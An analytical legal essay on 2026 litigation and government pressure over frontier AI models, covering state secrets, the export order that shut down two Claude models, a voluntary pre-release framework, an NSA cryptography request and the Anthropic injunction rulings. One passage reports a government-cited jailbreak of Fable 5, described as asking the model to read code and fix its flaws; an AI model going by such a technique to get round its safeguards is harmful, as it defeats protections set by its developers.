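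In *Reynolds* the widows were denied a document but could have continued their suit. Courts will dismiss a case altogether if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secrets, if the government needs them for a valid defense, or if any trial would risk exposing them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, spent years suing over the National Security Agency's copying of internet traffic. It argued that its communications were so numerous and widespread that the agency must have copied some of them. In 2021 a divided federal appeals court in Virginia agreed that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to go forward, but ended the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the program worked.

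The state secrets privilege can also hurt contractors. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and blamed the builders for falling behind. They answered that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court unanimously held that if secrets prevent a court from judging that defense, it should leave both sides where they were when the suit began.

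An AI developer that sues over a military use of its model could end up in the same position. The D.C. Circuit was able to discuss the use of Claude in the Venezuela operation partly because press reports about it were already in the record. If Anthropic had needed the operational files to disprove Michael's account, the government could have claimed the privilege over them. A claim that the Department had crossed the limit on surveillance would be even harder to litigate, since the evidence would almost certainly be classified.

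### People harmed by a military operation

Someone whose relative dies in a strike that an AI model helped to plan could easily show a concrete injury. Courts usually dismiss such cases for other reasons, mainly the political question doctrine, under which judges refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress.

In *Bancoult v. McNamara* (2006), former inhabitants of the Chagos Islands sued over their removal to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia. They had clearly lost their homes, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the national security decisions behind the removal. In 2010 the full court dismissed a suit by the owner of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, and in 2017 a panel dismissed one by the family of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike.

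A plaintiff might try to distinguish these cases by arguing that she is challenging a software error rather than a military judgment. The argument has some force, because whether a model mistook a school for a barracks is a factual question, and courts often decide why a machine failed. But a judge would also have to decide whether commanders were right to rely on the model, how much checking they should have done, and what risk to civilians was acceptable. These are close to the questions the D.C. Circuit has refused to answer. Even if a court did answer them, the government has not agreed to pay damages for injuries its forces cause in wartime combat, or for most injuries abroad.

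She could sue the developer instead, though defense contractors have immunities of their own. A person who fears a future strike is in an even weaker position. In 2010, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill, had no standing to sue on his son's behalf. A drone strike killed the son the following year.

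## Government pressure that leaves little for a court to review

A plaintiff with standing still needs a government decision to challenge. The March designations qualified because Hegseth had signed letters citing particular statutes. From June onward, the government pressed frontier developers in ways that are harder to challenge in court. It used an export law that Congress has largely exempted from judicial review, and it made requests that developers were formally free to refuse. No developer is known to have sued over either.

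### The June 12 export order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it turned both models off for everyone that day.

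In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had told it only verbally about a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. The company complied with the directive but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

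Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce telling a single exporter that it now needs a license. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

The legal basis for Lutnick's restriction was shaky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two authorities he cited. One is a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted foreigners from every country. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology.

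Both apply only if using a model counts as exporting it. Users receive answers to their prompts but never the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not restrict showing foreigners in the United States a program in its machine-readable form, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

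On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions by July 1.

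### What a judge could have reviewed

Someone who thinks an agency has misread its powers normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821, part of the export law, exempts Commerce's decisions from that act's provisions on court review and on public notice and comment. A challenger therefore cannot argue that the decision was arbitrary or pretextual, as Judge Lin found the Section 3252 designation to be. The exemption also weakens the challenger's argument about what the law means, because the Supreme Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act when it told judges in *Loper Bright* to interpret statutes for themselves.

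A company can still argue only that Commerce violated the Constitution or that it acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly beyond its powers. *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard the second claim is to win. In 2020, Commerce put a yarn maker in Xinjiang, in western China, on its list of restricted foreign companies over the alleged forced labor of Uyghurs. The company argued that Congress had not allowed Commerce to use the list against human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the listing. It held that a challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. It found none, because the law lets Commerce act on foreign policy grounds, which include human rights.

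American companies face the same test. That summer the D.C. Circuit also rejected a claim by FedEx, which objected that Commerce could penalize it for unknowingly carrying forbidden goods. In 2025, the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

The doubts about the June order would therefore have mattered less in court than they seem to. A judge applying ordinary review might well have decided that answering a prompt is not an export, but under the *Changji Esquel* test Commerce needed only an arguable reading. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called Commerce's legal authority "plausible".

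Anthropic might have done better with a procedural argument. The provision on interim controls covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. If Commerce had never put models like Fable through the identification process, it may have skipped a mandatory step. But Commerce could reply that it had also relied on the military-intelligence rule, and for Anthropic to win, a judge would have to reject Commerce's reading of that rule too.

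The obvious constitutional claim was retaliation. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Department, since Commerce had not explained why it singled out one company. But the evidence was much weaker than in the February case. Officials had not publicly insulted the company this time, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. Anthropic could also have demanded the unclassified evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see such evidence before the president made it sell its wind farms near a Navy site, even though the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

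The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting tools for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export law, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported.

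Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided the question it raised. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the question had been whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government cannot always end a lawsuit by withdrawing the measure. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List while he was suing, and the Supreme Court required officials to show that they would not repeat the conduct he had challenged. Legion could have tried that argument, but a small company with its tools back had little reason to pay for it.

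### A limited release and a voluntary framework

On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and gave the government the partners' names, saying it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Nobody is known to have sued over the twelve-day delay.

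There would have been little to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts review only final agency actions, which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as those that settle the agency's position and have legal consequences. OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing the request. Officials did not have to name a statute, make a finding or compile a record.

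By then the administration was setting up a regular version of this arrangement. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government early access to their strongest models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the Department, tests a model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark and decides whether the framework covers the model. The developer of a covered model gives the government access 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define these partners or limit how long their privileged access lasts, so a model might never reach the public.

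Trump wrote in the order that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that he had little choice, because courts would quickly block a permit system without a statute behind it. Calling the framework voluntary avoids that legal challenge. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the label false after what happened to Anthropic. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the program as a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

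If they are right, a developer could ask a court to treat the framework as binding. The D.C. Circuit similarly set aside an environmental guidance document in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) because the agency was enforcing it as if it were law. A developer would need evidence that officials punished a refusal or rejected a model outright. The June 12 order is suggestive but not conclusive, since Lutnick never mentioned the framework in the public parts of the letter, and Commerce may have been worried only about the jailbreak.

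Secrecy makes court review harder. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer cannot easily show that officials exceeded rules it has not read. Anyone can request the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses, without proving any other injury, but the government can withhold classified passages. A successful suit would at most release the document, without ending the pressure on developers.

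### The cryptography request

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The companies had made unexpectedly fast progress and had told the government about it themselves. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios story *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear whether all the laboratories had paused.

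Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Two days later, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on such work. No report names a law behind the possible limits, and no one is known to have sued.

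A formal ban on publishing the results would be much easier to challenge than the request. Mathematical papers are protected speech, and the judges in *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export rules on encryption, extended that protection to source code. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court held that the government must meet a heavy burden to justify any order against publication. An order to stop running experiments would be harder to challenge, because research is partly conduct. By making a request instead, the NSA may have obtained much of what it wanted without having to defend either kind of order in court.

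### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask, urge and criticize, but they may not use threats to get a private company to suppress speech for them. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told them she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's First Amendment claim to go forward. It asked whether the whole exchange conveyed a threat of punishment, considering Vullo's power over the insurer, what she said, and how the insurer reacted.

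Lloyd's was the company under pressure, but the NRA sued, because the pressure was meant to hurt the NRA for its views. Most of the AI cases don't combine pressure on a company with an intent to punish someone's views. The government apparently wanted to delay GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do, not because of any opinion it or OpenAI expressed. *Vullo* would fit better if officials demanded political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release, which the Center for American Progress thinks is easy to imagine. It might also protect researchers whom the NSA threatened for planning to publish. But winning on this theory does not guarantee a remedy. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

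*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, limits who else can sue. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing. The platforms had been removing such posts for their own reasons, so each plaintiff had to trace the removal of particular posts to particular officials and show that this was likely to happen again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought at least one of the users had shown both.

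OpenAI's customers would find it easier to prove causation than the *Murthy* plaintiffs did, because OpenAI said publicly that it limited the release at the government's request. But they would also have to show that officials had threatened OpenAI, which would be hard because the people who know what was said work for OpenAI and the government. By the time a judge could order them to testify, the model would be on general sale. In the cryptography case, even the companies' public statements don't make clear how far they cooperated.

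### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The clearest threat in any of these episodes was Hegseth's February warning that he might use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other orders. Hegseth chose the designations instead, so no court has ruled on the threat.

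If he had carried it out, Anthropic would have had a stronger legal position than it did in June. The act exempts its regulations from the usual rulemaking procedures but not from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so Anthropic could have sued the Department as soon as an order arrived. Testing an order by disobeying it also carries lighter penalties, at up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with up to 20 years and $1 million for willfully breaking the export law.

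Commerce's rules would have given Anthropic an argument on the merits. A supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Anthropic had kept its two limits in every version of the Department's usage policy, so it could have called them established terms. It could also have said that it does not sell a Claude retrained to drop its refusals. The government would have answered that a supplier cannot use its terms to choose which lawful military needs it will meet, and courts would probably have given weight to the president's view of what national defense requires. Anthropic seems to have had the stronger argument about retraining, because the Defense Production Act's main purpose is to move military orders to the front of the line, and requiring a new product goes beyond that.

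The act can also protect a company that gives in to government pressure. In a 1976 case, Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over late deliveries. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that it had put military work first during the Vietnam War, even though the government had mostly relied on informal requests. A developer that delayed a customer's order to satisfy the Department might try the same defense, leaving the customer unable to recover its losses.

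### Why the developers did not sue

Time was probably the biggest reason Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Negotiation got its models back in 19 days, while it waited more than five months for a final ruling on the Section 3252 designation. A lawsuit over the June order would have rested on a narrow legal claim, and the agency could have ended the harm with one letter. Breaking the order to test it would have exposed employees to prosecution. Anthropic first called the order a "misunderstanding" and later said it was "grateful to the administration", which suggests it was trying to settle quickly.

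OpenAI said it did not want government approval to become the "long-term default" but thought cooperation was the best way to get the models to more people, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The dates make that a reasonable inference, but OpenAI had other reasons to keep good relations with a large customer and regulator.

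Developers may also want the government to have some of this power. In its June statement, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security argues that leading companies benefit from an informal system because they, unlike smaller rivals, help choose the trusted partners. Both explanations fit what the companies did, even if the government made no threat.

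Fear also seems not to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic sued the Department over the designations in March while still hoping to sell to it. The difference was partly what it stood to lose. In March, the Department had called the company a security risk for an indefinite period and negotiation had already failed, whereas in June officials were still offering a way out. On cryptography, the companies had brought their findings to the government, and they may agree that the work is dangerous.

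Several proposals would make it harder for officials to avoid review. War on the Rocks published one for a statutory agency that could restrict a model only after an independently validated finding and a written determination. Courts could review the agency's orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines. The proposal would have helped Anthropic and Legion in June, because Commerce would have had to give its reasons. OpenAI agreed to wait on GPT-5.6 without an order, so the proposal would do less in that case unless Congress also required officials to put their requests to developers in writing.

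## Emergency relief: why one ban was frozen and the other was not

A lawsuit against the government takes months to reach a final ruling, and both of Anthropic's cases took more than five. To limit the harm in the meantime, a court can suspend the government's action while it decides whether the action is lawful. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked two courts to suspend two designations that Hegseth had dated the same day. On March 26, Judge Lin froze the Section 3252 designation, along with the President's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity". On April 8, the D.C. Circuit left the Section 4713 designation in force.

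### Two tests with the same four parts

Lin applied the Supreme Court's test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups argued that the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California harmed marine mammals. A party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later ruling could not undo it or compensate for it.

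The Court then lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. In this leading case on injunctions, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm the groups described, which was enough to decide the outcome even if the groups were likely to win.

The D.C. Circuit applied *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian, sought to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Supreme Court told judges considering a stay to ask whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that he is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would seriously injure others, and where the public interest lies. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, called the first two questions the most critical.

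When the government is the opponent, the last two questions merge. The government is supposed to act for the public, so counting its hardship and the public interest separately would often count the same thing twice. But the public also has an interest in officials obeying the law, and a judge still has to weigh that against what the government wants to do.

In *Two Courts, Two Postures*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, Lee (2026) says both courts were right on their own terms. He attributes the D.C. Circuit's refusal to the higher bar for a stay and to the merging of the last two factors. Neither explains the refusal very well. Lin merged the same two factors, as Ninth Circuit precedent required. The higher bar is a "strong showing" on the chance of winning, which the D.C. Circuit never assessed. The courts differed mainly in which factor they started from and in what kind of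 harm they thought Anthropic was suffering.

### What Lin's injunction restored

When it sued on March 9, Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order, the fastest relief a trial court can give. At a 21-minute video conference the next day, Lin chose a slightly slower route so that the government could respond and both sides could submit evidence. This also gave Anthropic its first look at Emil Michael's memorandum, the Department's main explanation of the risk, which the government filed on March 17 to oppose the injunction.

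The first factor, likelihood of success, decided the case. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on retaliation, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, as it later did. Most of the other factors followed from that finding. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, losing a constitutional right is irreparable harm, and a likely constitutional violation weighs heavily in favor of an injunction because everyone has a stake in upholding the Constitution.

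She also had evidence of financial harm. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed close to signing, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover such losses from it.

The one specific harm the government identified was the danger that a hostile supplier would sabotage national security systems. Lin gave it no weight because her injunction did not require anyone to keep Claude on those systems. The government also asked for a bond, which is money a plaintiff may have to put up in case the injunction turns out to be wrong, to cover spending on Claude that it didn't want. Lin set the bond at only $100 because, she said, she was not ordering any spending.

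The government's lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to an order blocking the ban and said it was still assessing the situation, so Lin treated the threat as real and blocked the ban.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which put Lin's ruling into effect, returned both sides to their positions on February 27, before the President's post. It covered 17 agencies, including the Department and the National Endowment for the Arts. Lin left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that it had done anything to carry out the ban. The Department could still refuse to use Claude, move to other suppliers, or take any other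 lawful step available to it on February 27. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it, and Anthropic did not object to the delay.

Civilian agencies soon changed course. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had dropped Anthropic from its AI platform and its main contract schedule, but it restored the company to both, citing the injunction. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now*, the government reported to Lin on April 6 that it had withdrawn its earlier guidance and restored access to Anthropic's products.

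The injunction changed much less inside the Department. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reported that officials there circulated a compliance memorandum on April 2. But the Section 4713 designation still applied, and Lee noted that the Department went on canceling contracts and removing Claude on its 180-day schedule. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published the D.C. Circuit's order the day it was issued, with a note that the post's author was still trying to work out how the order fit with Lin's injunction.

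### Why the D.C. Circuit refused

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay. In the April 8 order, as The Volokh Conspiracy printed it, the three judges wrote that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they would also have to consider whether they could review it yet. They left those questions open because they thought the balance of hardship favored the government in any case.

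The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost sales even if it won. But they called its interests "primarily financial" and doubted that the losses were as large as it feared. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that Claude had risen to second place in the App Store.

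Against this, the judges weighed the war with Iran, during which they thought a stay would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology. They noted that the Department depended on Anthropic for regular updates and that the two had recently disagreed about which military uses the contract allowed. They also said relations had become so bad that Amodei had called the Department's statements "just straight up lies".

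That last point is awkward because Anthropic claimed the government was retaliating against it for criticism, and the judges counted one of its criticisms as a reason to leave the ban in place. A buyer may well find it hard to work with a supplier that calls it a liar, but the judges had put off deciding whether the Department could lawfully act for that reason.

Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, questioned the rest of the reasoning in National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. He doubted that suspending the designation would make the Department keep using Claude. He also noted that a ceasefire had paused the war by the time he wrote, shortly after the order, though it might not hold.

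McCarthy is right about the Department's own purchases, but his argument is weaker for its contractors, because the designation also barred them from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Department work. If the judges had suspended the designation, the Department would have needed another way to remove Claude from those projects, probably contract by contract. That would have been a real burden in wartime, but a smaller one than having to keep an unwanted supplier. The judges could have reduced it further by stating, as Lin did, that the Department remained free to change suppliers.

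They did grant Anthropic's backup request for a faster schedule and heard argument on May 19, less than six weeks later. McCarthy called this "lightning speed".

### Whether a company that keeps talking has been harmed

Anthropic kept criticizing the government's position after the designation, and the two courts drew opposite conclusions from this. Lin held that a company can show harm without falling silent. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, it is enough that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, which the government did not deny. The D.C. Circuit judges wrote that Anthropic had not shown any chill on its speech during the lawsuit, so any continuing harm from the alleged retaliation was financial. This was consistent with their court's earlier rulings, including *Chaplaincy of Full Gospel Churches v. England* (2006), which said that a plaintiff seeking emergency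 relief on a free speech claim must show that the government's action would chill what she is doing or plans to do.

If a court treats the company's harm as harm to speech, that harm continues for as long as the punishment does, and no later payment can make up for it. If the court treats it as only lost revenue, it will weigh that loss against the needs of the armed forces, and the company will nearly always lose.

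The D.C. Circuit's approach has some logic, because emergency relief is meant to prevent harm during the case, and a company that is still speaking freely has not been silenced. But the approach gives the least protection to speakers who refuse to be intimidated, and it ignores others who might take the punishment as a warning. The AI company employees who warned of a chill on professional debate filed briefs in both courts. Lin counted that chill as harm to the public, while the D.C. Circuit judges accepted the brief but did not discuss the point.

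Lin's injunction may also have made a stay harder to get. The D.C. Circuit judges wrote that Anthropic's losses could be significant, particularly if other agencies followed the Department in dropping Claude, but by then Lin had blocked the order telling those agencies to do so. The judges did not mention her ruling, but it left them with a narrower ban to consider, and the harm from that ban was easier to describe as a contained financial risk.

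### Why the government did not ask for an emergency stay

Lin had delayed her injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it. The government appealed on April 2, the last of those days, but is not known to have asked for a suspension. On April 22 it asked the court to put the whole appeal on hold, and the court agreed on April 27. According to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026), the government said the D.C. Circuit's ruling might narrow the issues or "obviate the need" for the appeal.

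That explains the pause, but not why the government did not request a stay. Most likely, it would have had trouble showing irreparable harm. The injunction allowed the Department to stop using Claude, and the Section 4713 designation was already keeping Claude out of Department contracts. The government could hardly claim to urgently need Hegseth's ban on commercial activity after telling Lin that the ban had no legal effect. Its best remaining argument concerned the President's authority over civilian agencies, where the security reasons were weakest.

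The government also had a tactical reason to wait, because a stay request would have invited the Ninth Circuit to say whether the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic. An unfavorable answer would have come just as the government was preparing its D.C. Circuit brief. After April 8, the government knew that the D.C. Circuit judges were at least receptive to its view of military need. Officials were also talking to Anthropic again that month, which may have made seeking emergency relief less attractive.

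When Lin issued her final ruling in August, she refused the government another seven-day delay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The Supreme Court's emergency rulings

The government's restraint was unusual. When a trial judge blocks a federal policy, the government can ask the appeals court for a stay and then apply to the Supreme Court, which often decides such applications without oral argument and sometimes without giving reasons. Critics call this the shadow docket. The second Trump administration had filed 41 emergency applications by September 28, 2026, according to *Trump's shadow docket blitz hits a new milestone* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Obama and George W. Bush administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

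The administration has usually won its emergency applications to the Supreme Court. In March 2026, *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (Bannon, 2026) put its success rate at 80 percent. *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026), which covers all applicants, found that the full Court granted emergency relief 31 times in the term that ended in October 2025 and 21 times in the next one, compared with eight to ten times a term about five years ago.

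The administration and its critics explain these numbers differently. A Justice Department spokesperson told Walker that lower courts had often blocked lawful policies, and that without quick relief any administration's priorities could spend years in litigation. Stephen Spaulding of the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, said the administration was claiming emergencies that did not exist. Both accounts could be partly true, because a president who acts mostly by executive order will draw more injunctions and have more reason to fight them.

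A 2025 ruling in *United States v. Shilling* is close to the Anthropic dispute. A judge in Washington State had blocked the Department's ban on military service by transgender people. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let the ban take effect while the case continued, over three dissents and without explanation. But the government does not win every case involving the armed forces. In *Trump v. Illinois*, in December 2025, the Court refused to let the President deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area because he had not identified a law that probably allowed it.

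The government chooses which losses to take to the Supreme Court, and presumably chooses the ones it expects to reverse, so its 80 percent success rate is not the probability that Lin's injunction would have been overturned. Several of its wins in 2025 concerned orders to pay out grants or to keep in office officials whom the President had fired. Lin had not ordered the government to spend money or use Claude. The government's decision to leave her injunction alone is some evidence that its lawyers thought it would be hard to overturn.

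Unexplained rulings also make it hard for other judges to know what the Court has decided. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the justices said that their emergency orders do not settle the merits but should guide lower courts in similar cases. When an order gives no reasons, a judge cannot tell whether the government won on the law or on the balance of hardship. Vladeck complained that the Court again gave no reasons on September 29, 2026, when it allowed the government to resume deporting people to countries other than their own. The D.C. Circuit's April order did explain its grounds, and nobody could reasonably read it as a ruling that the designation was legal.

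### How far an injunction can reach

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits whom an emergency order can protect. Several judges had barred the government from applying President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship to anyone in the country, including people who had not sued. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that such injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a judge may go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Other people may still benefit incidentally, as neighbors do when a court orders a man to turn down loud music that keeps the plaintiff awake.

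Lin's injunction fits this rule, although it covered 17 agencies. The President's order named only Anthropic, the plaintiff, and blocking the order at a single agency would have left the company shut out of the others. Contractors and civil servants who wanted to keep using Claude benefited in the same way as the neighbors.

*CASA* would matter more if the government punished several developers at once or adopted a general rule. If a developer successfully challenged Hegseth's January memorandum, which requires "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, a judge could probably stop the Department from applying the memorandum to that developer, but its competitors would still have to accept the clause or sue. They could try a class action, which the Court left available, or ask a judge to suspend the memorandum itself under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin suspended the Section 3252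 designation under that act, in addition to issuing her injunction. *CASA* did not decide whether the act lets a judge set aside a policy for everyone, so for now suspending the memorandum this way may be the better way to challenge a general rule on military AI.

### Do emergency rulings decide the dispute?

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *CASA* that the temporary status of a major federal policy is often very important, because a final ruling can take years. Critics of the shadow docket likewise complain that the emergency ruling is, in practice, the final one. Anthropic's cases support this up to a point. Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in April and again in September.

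The April refusal also had effects that a later win could not easily reverse. The Department's 180-day deadline to remove Anthropic's products passed around September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the designation was legal. McCarthy reported in April that the Department was already phasing in OpenAI's models as it phased Claude out. If the full court reverses the designation, Anthropic will be able to compete for the work again, but the Department's staff will have had months to get used to other suppliers.

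Even with a stay of the designation, Anthropic would probably have lost most of its direct sales, though it might have kept some work through contractors and lost less of its reputation. Lin's injunction made a bigger difference because many civilian agencies had dropped Claude only on the President's order, and they could go back to it once she blocked that order.

The emergency rulings were a poorer guide to the law. Judge Henderson joined the April order, which had no dissent, and then voted against the designation in September. The two votes were consistent because in April she had agreed only that the military's needs outweighed Anthropic's losses for the time being.

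## What counts as a supply-chain risk, and whether judges can assess a model

In April, Judge Henderson and her two D.C. Circuit colleagues put off deciding whether a company that openly limits the use of its product is a supply-chain risk. In September they had to answer without precedent. Law & Crime's *'I see no evidence'* reports that Judge Rao pointed out at the May argument that no court had interpreted Section 4713 before.

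Congress has defined "supply chain risk" twice. Judge Lin quoted the older definition, from 2010, in her final ruling, and Judge Katsas quoted the newer one in his opinion.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
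| What they do it to | the design, production, operation or upkeep of a national security system | the same stages, plus disposal, for a wider range of information technology |
| To what end | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |

### An "adversary" that argues in public

Emil Michael wrote in his March memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the Section 3252 definition of a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, which have little in common with a position a supplier takes openly in a negotiation. The Senate report on the 2010 law described a fear of counterfeit or malicious code, and the Department's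 2012 instructions defined the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

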